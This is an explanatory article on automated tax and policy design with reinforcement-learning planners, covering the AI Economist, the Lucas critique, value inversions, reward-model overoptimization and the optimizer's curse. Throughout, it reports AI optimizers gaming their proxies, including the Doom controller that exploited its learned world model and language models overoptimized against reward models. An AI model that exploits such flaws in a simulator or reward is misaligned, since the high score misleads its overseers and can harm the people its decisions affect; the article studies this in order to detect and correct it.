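# When policy optimizers exploit errors in simulated agents, and how to detect it before deployment

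## How a program designs policy by trial in a simulated society

Automated policy design uses an optimization program to search for a public policy, such as a tax schedule, a transfer or an epidemic rule. The program tries candidates on a simulated population and keeps the ones that score well. A government can seldom try even two tax codes on its citizens and compare them, but a computer can test an enormous number on simulated citizens. The method's weakness is that the score comes from the simulator. A policy can score well because it would make people better off, but it can also score well because the search has found a bug, an artifact of the simulation or a wrong assumption about how people behave, and then it may fail when applied to real people.

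The planner is the program that searches for a policy. It maximizes simulated welfare, which is computed inside the simulator. Real welfare is the value the same quantity would have among real people under the same policy.

### Simulated people who learn

An agent-based simulation represents each person as an agent with its own money, skills and position. At every time step, each agent takes an action, such as working, buying or staying at home, and the simulator updates the world accordingly. Total output and inequality result from these individual decisions rather than being entered by hand. The agent model is the part of the simulator that determines what each agent does.

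Reinforcement learning produces a decision rule by trial and error. The program begins by acting more or less at random, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that earned more. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* gives the example of the video game Pong, where a reward for each returned ball is enough to turn a paddle that moves at random into one that returns every volley. The decision rule is usually a neural network that takes what the agent can observe and outputs a probability for each available action. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a "policy", which can be confused with government policy when the subject is taxation.

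Two-level optimization adds a planner to a simulation of such agents. The planner sets a rule, the agents respond, and the planner adjusts the rule based on the resulting welfare. For a tax τ, the planner tries to maximize W(τ, b(τ)), where W is welfare and b(τ) is the behaviour the agents settle into when each does the best it can under τ. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. Scoring even one tax properly requires finding b(τ), which is itself an optimization problem. Solving that problem from scratch for every candidate tax would take too long, so the planner and the agents often learn at the same time, which means the planner's scores come from agents that are still learning.

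### The AI Economist

The standard example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Salesforce and Harvard, which trained a tax-setting planner together with four or ten agents in a small simulated world named Gather-Trade-Build. The agents move over a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on building skill. Each agent has 50 possible actions: four moves, 44 buy and sell orders at different prices, building, and doing nothing. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour. Agents with little building skill learn to gather and sell, while skilled ones learn to buy materials and build, although nobody programmed that division of work.

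One run, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps, divided into 10 tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, either by choosing one of 21 rates (0% to 100% in steps of five points) or by keeping the current rate. With 21 possible rates in each bracket, there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and returns the revenue to the agents in equal shares. The planner receives data on incomes, inventories and market prices but not on the agents' skills.

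Each agent learns to maximize its utility, which depends on the coins C it holds after tax and the labour L it has done so far:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

The positive number η sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With η = 0.5, going from 100 to 200 coins adds about 8 units of utility, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds about 3. Each unit of labour subtracts one unit of utility, however much the agent has already worked.

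Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. The utilitarian objective is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income, so that a gain to a poor agent counts for more. The other objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes. Equality is 1 − (N/(N−1)) × gini, where N is the number of agents and gini is the Gini index of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one agent holds everything.

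Training the planner and the agents together is unstable because every tax change alters what the agents should do. The researchers therefore trained the agents for 50 million steps without taxes, then for another billion with them. Early in the taxed phase, they kept the planner's taxes close to random so that the agents encountered a wide range of tax schedules. When the planner started learning too soon, it failed to improve welfare. One reason they give is that agents that had not yet learned to behave sensibly distorted the planner's reward.

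The main point of comparison was the Saez tax, a formula from optimal tax theory. It sets the marginal rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z))

Here G is the weight that society gives to people with incomes above z, a describes the shape of the income distribution, and e is the elasticity of income, or how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep after tax. A larger elasticity gives a lower rate. In a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the learned tax and the Saez tax were nearly the same, which is good evidence that the search works. In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the learned tax beat the Saez tax by more than 8% on the utilitarian objective and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

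Zheng and colleagues made the Saez tax a fair baseline by tuning its elasticity to the simulation. A standard regression on the agents' incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but they also searched over other values and used the one that produced the highest welfare under the formula, which was about 3. At G = 0.5 and a = 2, raising e from 0.87 to 3 cuts the tax rate from 22% to 8%. Both taxes were therefore fitted to the same simulated world, and all four gains are in simulated welfare. Zheng and colleagues state that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

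### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in people's behaviour, estimated under one policy, can break when the policy changes, because people take the policy into account when they decide how to act. His best-known example is the link between inflation and output. Suppose sellers produce more when their own price rises faster than they expected prices in general to rise. While average inflation stays the same, higher inflation will consistently go with higher output in the data. But if a government permanently raises inflation to increase output, it gets no lasting gain, because sellers come to expect the higher rate. Lucas held that policy comparisons made with the econometric models of his day were invalid, however well those models had forecast.

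Zheng and colleagues list as an advantage of their framework that it "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", since its agents adapt along with the tax. This is partly right, because the agents retrain under a new tax schedule and find responses that no one specified for them, whereas an estimated equation would carry over habits learned under the old schedule. Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *ADAGE* for their more general two-level framework, in which a government and a population of households learn together.

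But a simulator whose agents re-optimize under each policy still assumes that what underlies their behaviour stays stable. In his inflation example, Lucas expected people's tastes for working now rather than later, and the technology of production, to stay reasonably stable, and a model should rest on such things. A simulator built this way is right about a new tax only if it has the tastes and the technology right. In the AI Economist, the researchers set them by hand, tuning η, the skills and the labour costs until trained agents under a U.S.-style tax had roughly the income distribution of the United States in 2018. That match constrains behaviour under one tax. Agents with another combination of skills and labour costs could have much the same distribution and respond quite differently when the top rate doubles.

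The list of actions available to the agents is also an assumption. They cannot hide income or leave the country, and their building skill stays fixed for the whole episode, so no tax can discourage them from learning a trade. A planner can therefore raise rates in the simulation without causing the evasion, emigration or lost training that might follow in a real society.

All agents share one neural network, which a standard learning algorithm trains to act rationally. Zheng and colleagues defend rationality as a fair assumption for taxes because the stakes are high and the situation repeats every year. But a learning algorithm does not necessarily produce the behaviour that economic theory predicts. *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (2025) reports that a firm trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulated labour market learned to extract excess profits. The paper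 attributes this to the algorithm treating market conditions as fixed, although firms jointly create them, and to cost and discounting assumptions that did not match those of the economic model. Trained agents may also be more rational than people. Brookings describes the AI Economist's agents as "preternaturally rational", and human players of the same game often earned less utility than the agents did.

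The preprint of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) went further and claimed that learned agents also avoid the problems of *ad hoc* behavioural rules. But a hand-set utility function combined with a training algorithm is better described as an indirect behavioural rule, more flexible than a written one and harder to inspect.

### Real gains, tax gaming and simulator exploits

When a learned tax scores well in the simulation, the gain may be real, meaning that people would respond as the agents did and their welfare would rise too.

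In tax gaming, by contrast, the agents exploit the tax schedule. In Gather-Trade-Build, agents with high incomes learned to bunch their earnings in some years and earn less in others, which lowers their total tax if the rate falls as income rises. For example, if the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on the rest, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. If the two rates are reversed, the steady earner pays 20 and the buncher 60. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw no tax gaming under the progressive U.S. schedule. People with some control over the timing of their income could well do the same as the agents, so a simulator that shows tax gaming is better in that respect. The planner's score already includes the lost revenue.

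A simulator exploit is a policy whose simulated gain depends on agents behaving in ways that the people they model would not. The planner's tax exploits a weakness in the agents, whereas in tax gaming the agents exploit a weakness in the tax. For example, agents might meet tax rates above 90% so rarely in training that their network never learns to cut back work at those rates. A planner that tried such rates would collect a lot of revenue from agents who keep building houses for almost nothing, and the simulation would show a large rise in equality with no loss of output. The planner can arrive at this policy without any intention to cheat, because it only maximizes its score.

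It can be hard to tell whether a gain is real or a simulator exploit. In the four-agent world, when the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the two least skilled agents earn less, although they never reach that bracket. The most skilled agent buys less wood and stone from them, and prices fall. The Saez formula ignores such links between people. The learned tax keeps rates low on those incomes, and the low-skilled agents earn 9% more from trading. The gain is real if high earners in a real economy support the incomes of low earners in this way, but it is at least partly a simulator exploit if the link is strong only because everyone in a world of four depends on one main builder. The utilitarian gain shrank from 8% to 2% in the ten-agent world, as one would expect if it were an exploit, but the map was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

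### Kinds of agent model and planner

The kinds of errors a simulator can make about people depend on where its agents' behaviour comes from. The oldest agent models use hand-written rules. In one of ADAGE's test markets, for example, "zero-intelligence" traders with no strategy trade with a learning dealer. Such rules are easy to read, but they do not adapt, so the Lucas critique fully applies to them. Other agents learn their behaviour by maximizing a reward, like those in the AI Economist and, more recently, the households in ADAGE's tax simulation.

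Other agents get their behaviour from data. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to reproduce the consumption and working hours that households reported in surveys, a technique called behavioural cloning. The simulated and observed distributions of consumption overlapped by 94.9%. The network was less accurate at predicting how individual households change, especially in their hours of work. This matters because much of a tax's effect comes from such changes. To address the problem, Mi and colleagues train the network on changes as well as levels, but it can still learn only responses to conditions that occur in the data.

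The newest kind of simulated person is the language-model agent, whose decisions come from prompting a language model. *LLM Economist* (2025) fills an economy with these agents and lets them vote periodically on the planner. The paper says this "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the institutions evolve with the economy. Voting changes who sets the tax, but it is not evidence that the agents respond to the tax as people would.

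Planners differ too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) separates planners that learn alongside learning citizens from a single planner that treats the rest of the economy as a fixed environment. Planners also differ in how they search. A reinforcement-learning planner needs only the scores of simulated runs. A gradient planner uses the slope of welfare, which is how much welfare would change with a small change in each tax rate, and adjusts the rates in the direction that raises welfare. If the simulator's code is differentiable, the program can compute the slope exactly. The two methods overlap. ADAGE, for example, improves its government and its households by alternating gradient steps, using approximate slopes.

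A language-model planner proposes policies in text. The one in *LLM Economist* reads the history of the economy and suggests a new tax schedule built around the current U.S. federal brackets, learning from scores returned in its prompt. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) trains a language model by reinforcement learning to act as policymaker inside equation-based models of the economy. Mi and colleagues let a language model test candidate taxes on their cloned households before choosing. This raised simulated GDP in 2025 by 10.29% under an epidemic shock and by 8.89% without one, compared with the same kind of model deciding without the simulator.

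## Why optimization seeks out a model's errors

Every planner, whatever its method of search, compares policies by a score that mixes real welfare with the simulator's errors. For a policy p,

S(p) = R(p) + g(p)

Here S is simulated welfare, R is real welfare, and g is the transfer gap, the amount by which the simulator overstates a policy's welfare. If the gap were the same for every policy, the simulator would still rank policies correctly. But the gap usually differs between policies. Because the planner optimizes only the sum, S, it moves towards policies with a high g as well as those with a high R.

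The errors influence the search more as it goes on. Near the best real policy, a small change in the policy barely alters real welfare, R, but the slope of g need not be zero there. Suppose a planner sets a single tax rate. Real welfare peaks at a rate of 45%, but simulated welfare peaks at 60% because the simulated agents are more willing than people to keep working at high tax rates. A planner that starts at 20% and raises the rate improves real welfare until it reaches 45%. From there to 60%, each increase raises simulated welfare and lowers real welfare.

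Researchers have measured this effect in agents trained inside a learned imitation of a video game and in language models trained on a learned imitation of human judgement. In both settings, they could compare the score with the truth.

### An agent that cheated in its own dream

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of its environment from recorded data, then uses that "world model" to plan or to train a policy. Model exploitation occurs when a policy does well in the model only because the model is wrong.

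*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the classic case, which uses a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random and trained two neural networks on them. The first compressed each frame into 64 numbers. The second used those numbers and the player's move to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network could then replace the game, and they trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable parameters entirely inside this "dream".

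In some games during early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement can do in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations far from the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. They add that the controller could read the network's internal memory, which amounts to seeing the game engine's internal state as well as the screen. A tax planner that could read its simulated citizens' skills directly would have a similar advantage.

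The researchers added randomness to the dream, through a setting called the temperature, to make cheating harder. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The last column is the dream score minus the real score.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
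| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A player that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the dream's monsters failed to shoot no matter what the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored well and training could not select for skill. A simulator can therefore produce a large transfer gap without the optimizer having to search for a fault.

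More randomness made the dream harder than the game, which closed the gap between the two scores and even reversed it. But with too much randomness the controller learned little, and its real score fell again at a temperature of 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting because they could run each controller 100 times in the real game.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, argues that a neural network's complexity gives an optimizer more to exploit when the network is used as an environment. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes similar failures in physical robots that planned their movements with a learned video-prediction model. The robots performed inconsistently because the planner exploited inaccuracies in the model and in the reward function.

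Gradient-based planners face the same problem. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) improve a few candidate action sequences by following the gradient of the predicted return. They warn that this search may query the world model on state-action pairs absent from its training data, so they subtract a penalty where several estimates of future reward disagree. The penalty is related to pessimistic methods such as MOReL, which treat poorly known situations as dead ends.

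### Value inversions

A more accurate world model is presumably harder to exploit. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) asked whether any imperfect model could be safe, meaning that it never ranks two policies in the wrong order.

The analysis uses a Markov decision process, a standard description of a decision problem. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. Its value, J, is the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. For a tax planner, the state is the condition of the economy and an action is a choice of rates. The agent model is part of the transition model, since what people do determines which state comes next.

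A value inversion is a pair of policies, π and π′, that the simulator and reality rank in opposite ways:

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

In the single-tax-rate example, 58% and 50% form such a pair because the simulator ranks 58% higher, but real people would be better off under 50%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two transition models exploitable if at least one value inversion exists between them.

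Their main theorem is that any two nontrivial, nonequivalent models are exploitable on every set of policies that contains an open subset. A model is trivial if every policy has the same value in it, as almost happened in the Doom dream at the lowest temperature. Two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, even if they disagree about the values. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy that can be reached from it by slightly changing the action probabilities.

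By definition, models that are not equivalent order some policies differently. The theorem shows that they can't differ only in ties, where one model ranks two policies as equal and the other does not. It also rules out a model that ranks all the good policies correctly and errs only about bad ones.

The proof compares the directions of change in the action probabilities that raise value fastest in each model. If the two directions differ at any policy, some small step raises value in one model and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after that step form an inverted pair. If the open subset contains no inverted pair, the directions must therefore agree everywhere in it. But value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so directions that agree throughout one small region agree throughout the whole space, and the models are then equivalent. The theorem therefore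 applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best value, and also to the set of policies that choose one action almost every time.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove the result only for finite sets of states and actions, and leave continuous and partly hidden states to future work. These limits matter for public policy because a tax rate that can take any value is a continuous action, and a planner that cannot see people's skills has only partial information.

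Many candidate policies also don't form an open subset, which requires that the planner can adjust its behaviour in each state separately. A flat tax that applies in all conditions, for example, has only one adjustable number. An error can then affect only some of the policies, and the simulator in the tax example ranks all rates below 45% correctly. Inversions still occur wherever simulated and real welfare move in opposite directions as the rate changes, but the theorem no longer guarantees them in every region.

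### The safe horizon

Some inversions are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, under which two models are ε-exploitable only if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways and each does so by a margin of more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

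The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that count towards the score. The model error δ is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event in the next step, across all states and actions.

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerated inversion of 1, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. The researchers' two-state example illustrates this. A system earns 1 per step while it stays in a good state and nothing once it falls into a permanent bad state. In the simulator, action A is safe and action B carries a 1% risk of falling at each step. In reality, A carries that risk and B is safe. Over an effective horizon of 11, the safe action earns 11 and the risky one earns 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10. A is therefore better than B by exactly 1 in the simulator and worse by exactly 1 in reality. With a longer horizon, the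 inversion exceeds the tolerance.

Errors compound over time, so long simulations need very accurate models. For an effective horizon of 1,000 steps and a tolerated inversion of 10, which is 1% of the highest possible score, the model error can be at most about 0.00001. Tolerating an inversion of one-eleventh of the highest score, as in the 11-step case, raises that limit only to about 0.0001. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a simulator predicts people's responses to a new tax this accurately. The worst-case error δ covers all states and actions, including those nobody has observed, where past data cannot measure the error.

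The formula guarantees safety within the horizon, but a simulator may also be safe beyond it. The two-state example puts the error where it does the most damage. Another simulator with the same δ could rank every important pair of policies correctly over a much longer horizon.

### Whether a planner would find an inversion

The theorem proves that an inverted pair exists but doesn't give the probability that a planner will encounter one. The pair could be two nearly identical policies whose order doesn't matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider small, rare inversions unlikely to pose a meaningful safety problem in practice.

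This would be a good defence if planners picked policies at random, but they search for the one with the highest simulated welfare. Ties aside, a planner that finds this policy has chosen the worse policy of an inverted pair, unless it is also the best in reality. The simulator ranks it above the truly best policy, even though it would produce less welfare in reality.

That inversion may still be harmless, because the government's alternative to the new policy is the status quo, not the truly best policy. Since S = R + g, the new policy's real gain over the status quo equals its simulated gain minus the difference between the two policies' transfer gaps. If the simulated gain is 8 and the simulator overstates the new policy by 5 more than it overstates the status quo, the real gain is 3, and adopting the policy is worthwhile even though part of its score came from error. If the difference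 is 10, the government loses 2 by adopting it. The harmful inversion is between the new policy and the status quo, and its likelihood depends on the simulator and on how hard the planner searches.

### Wrong models and wrong rewards

A planner can also model people correctly but optimize the wrong objective, for instance total output when the public also cares about equality. This kind of failure is called reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 by the same kind of inversion, but with two reward functions in one environment instead of two transition models for one task. They also proved that it is unavoidable, in the same sense, on sets of policies that contain an open subset. Their result is a special case of a theorem by Bhamidipaty and colleagues.

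The two failures differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, apart from degenerate cases, for any such list some imperfect reward function never inverts the order of the policies. The conditions behind this guarantee are not sufficient for transition models, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions would be. The main theorem therefore does not apply to a government that compares ten fixed tax schedules, but the government has no assurance that the simulator ranks them correctly.

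Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. If a wrong model ranks two policies in the wrong order, there is a wrong reward function that ranks them the same way in the real world. This gives some reason to expect that experiments on wrong reward functions will be informative about wrong simulators. The reverse does not hold, because some cases of reward hacking can't be rewritten as model exploitation. If the reward depends only on which action the planner takes, a wrong reward function can reverse the ranking of two policies, but a wrong transition model can't, because what happens after the action doesn't affect the score.

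### Reward models under pressure

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers then optimize the language model for the reward model's score. The reward model is a proxy for the people, much as an agent model is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the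 results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the method selects the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and defined d as its square root. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

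As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

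They interpret the two terms as different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. Then only a share Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of any extra proxy score is real, which is half when the variances are equal. This noise makes the real gain smaller than predicted. Researchers who optimize in simulation call this overestimate simulation optimization bias. But the noise cannot make the true score fall while the proxy score rises.

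Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data, where patterns from that data no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better within the data, so the proxy learns to score them higher, and optimization then produces answers that are far too long. In public policy, the first kind of error leads to disappointment and the second to harm.

Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of spreading the optimization over k rounds, with new labels and a freshly trained proxy in each. Under reinforcement learning, this adds βd log k to the gold score if the constants stay the same in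 every round and the distances add up.

### Newer results on reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended these curves to methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. The decline therefore does not depend on having a separate reward model. A 2025 paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan analyses the trade-off between reward and distance from the original policy under assumptions about the proxy, but takes the data used to build the proxy as given.

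The role of the data is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They show that in a simplified model the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Each possible answer in the model has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the best an optimizer can do is to pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Allowing K to grow beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

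To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, the predicted √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M when labels were noiseless. The experiments are strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

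The theory also helps explain when a decline occurs. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so any policy's expected proxy score equals its expected true score, and optimizing the proxy harder cannot reduce the expected true score. The curves in Gao and colleagues' paper fall because real proxies make confident predictions where they have no data. A simulator with one fixed set of behavioural assumptions does the same when a planner uses it to evaluate tax rates that nobody has experienced.

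### How far the analogy reaches

The argument from S = R + g applies unchanged to public policy. A planner optimizes policy in an imperfect simulation of society, harder search favours policies that the simulator overrates, and the worst overestimates are likely to lie far from the conditions its designers checked. However, the fitted curves can't be used to predict where real welfare would peak, because they rely on KL divergence, which measures how much a language model's answers have changed and has no agreed counterpart for the distance between two tax schedules.

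Many errors in agent models come from assumptions about human behaviour that designers wrote into them. A world model of Doom, by contrast, errs because its network has seen too little of the game, and its designers can record more. In the AI Economist, for example, simulated citizens cannot hide income. Surveying more households will not correct that error, and a law that relates gains to the number of data points does not describe it. Where researchers do fit behaviour to data, the data seldom cover the extreme policies that a planner may prefer.

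People also respond to the policy. Taxpayers look for ways around a new rule, and more of them may succeed in its fifth year than in its first, so the transfer gap can widen after adoption. By contrast, Doom's monsters follow the same program whoever is playing, and the gold model scores an answer the same before and after optimization. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention the Lucas critique as a related failure in economics, but their theorem compares two fixed transition models. The transition model can stay fixed if people's expectations are part of the state, but the simulator must then also be right about how those expectations change, which gives the planner another possible error to exploit.

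The greatest difference is that a government cannot observe real welfare under each candidate policy. Ha and Schmidhuber tested every controller in the real game, and Gao and colleagues scored every optimized model with the gold model, so both could see the real score fall and choose a point before the decline. A government observes real welfare only under the status quo policy, in one history that also contains recessions, elections and epidemics. It cannot track how real welfare changes as the planner optimizes further, or collect fresh behavioural data under each new candidate as developers can collect fresh labels. The simulated score will rise as the planner searches, and the rise looks the same before and after real welfare peaks.

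## Correcting the predicted gain for having picked the best-scoring policy

The score a planner reports for its best policy is too high on average, even if the simulator has no systematic fault. Every score contains some error, and a policy with an upward error is more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proved that anyone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. An auditor can correct part of the overestimate without any data on real people, so this is a sensible first check.

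### Why the winner's score is too high

Let R_i be real welfare under policy i, and V_i the planner's estimate of it. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so that V_i would average R_i if the planner repeated the scoring many times. Call the policy with the highest estimate w and the truly best policy b. Then

V_w − R_w ≥ V_w − R_b ≥ V_b − R_b

The first inequality holds because R_b is at least as large as R_w, and the second because V_w is at least as large as V_b. The truly best policy is the same whatever the errors turn out to be, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's overestimate, must therefore average zero or more. This proof comes from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019). *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) shows that the average is above zero whenever the errors could make the wrong option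 win.

Suppose that 100 policies are all as good as the status quo, and that the planner scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2% of welfare. If F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that the largest of the 100 is below x is F(x)^100. The largest error therefore averages 2.51 standard deviations, so the best-scoring policy appears to raise welfare by about 5% even though its real gain is zero.

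| Equally good policies scored | Winner's average overestimate, in standard deviations | The same, if the standard deviation is 2% of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% |

The average never exceeds √(2 log n) standard deviations for n policies.

The overestimate is largest when the policies are equally good. If one policy is clearly better than the rest, it usually scores highest because it is better, and its error averages close to zero. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations. The original article gave 0.22 because of a programming error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*.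 The wrong figures still appear elsewhere, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. With the options two standard deviations apart, the overestimate is still 0.21, about four times the figure first published.

Errors that policies share also reduce the overestimate. In an example of Smith and Winkler's that Ben-Haim reprints, two equally good options each have an even chance of scoring too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option scores too high 75% of the time, and the higher score is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always equal, the average overestimate is zero. If every pair of policies has errors with correlation ρ, the figures in the table shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the 5% becomes 2.5%. Two tax schedules that differ by one percentage point in one bracket probably have nearly the same error,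 so a planner that scores thousands of such variants gets far fewer than thousands of independent errors.

### Policies with unequal errors

A simulator usually predicts the effects of a small reform better than those of a radical one. Suppose that 50 cautious policies have errors with a standard deviation of 1%, 50 radical ones have errors with a standard deviation of 4%, and the true gain of all 100 is zero. On average, the best-scoring cautious policy appears to gain about 2.2%, and the best-scoring radical one about 9%. A radical policy therefore almost always scores highest, and its gain is overestimated by much more than in the first example. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a case where this effect leads to a worse choice. One box of coins has a reliable estimate of 50, while nine others have very noisy estimates, the highest of which is 60.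 All nine noisy boxes actually hold 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest estimate yields five fewer coins than choosing the one with the reliable estimate.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker believed before the analysis. If true gains and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

E[R | V] = m + k(V − h − m), with k = s² / (s² + t²)

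This rearranges the formula in Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's paper. Here m is the average true gain of the policies being considered, s is the standard deviation of their true gains, t is the standard deviation of the errors, and h is the average overestimate across all policies before selection. As with a noisy reward model, the factor k is the share of any extra score that is real. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards m.

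If m and h are zero, s is 1% and t is 2%, then k is 0.2. The best-scoring of 100 such policies has a predicted gain of 5.6% on average. Shrinkage cuts this to 1.1%, which is also that policy's average true gain. If the prior beliefs are right, the true gain of the policy with the highest corrected estimate equals that estimate on average, whatever the shape of the distributions.

When all policies have the same k and m, shrinkage lowers the predicted gains without changing the ranking. When the errors differ, it can change which policy ranks first. For example, if s is 2%, a radical policy that scores 6% with an error of 4% shrinks to 1.2%, while a cautious one that scores 4% with an error of 1% shrinks only to 3.2%.

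Subtracting the average overestimate, h, without allowing for the size of the errors can make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with 20 options. Ten have accurate estimates that are too high by 2 on average, and the other ten have very noisy estimates that are too high by only 0.1 on average. Subtracting these averages lowers the accurate estimates more than the noisy ones, so the noisy options are chosen even more often, and the true value of the chosen option falls by about 0.4.

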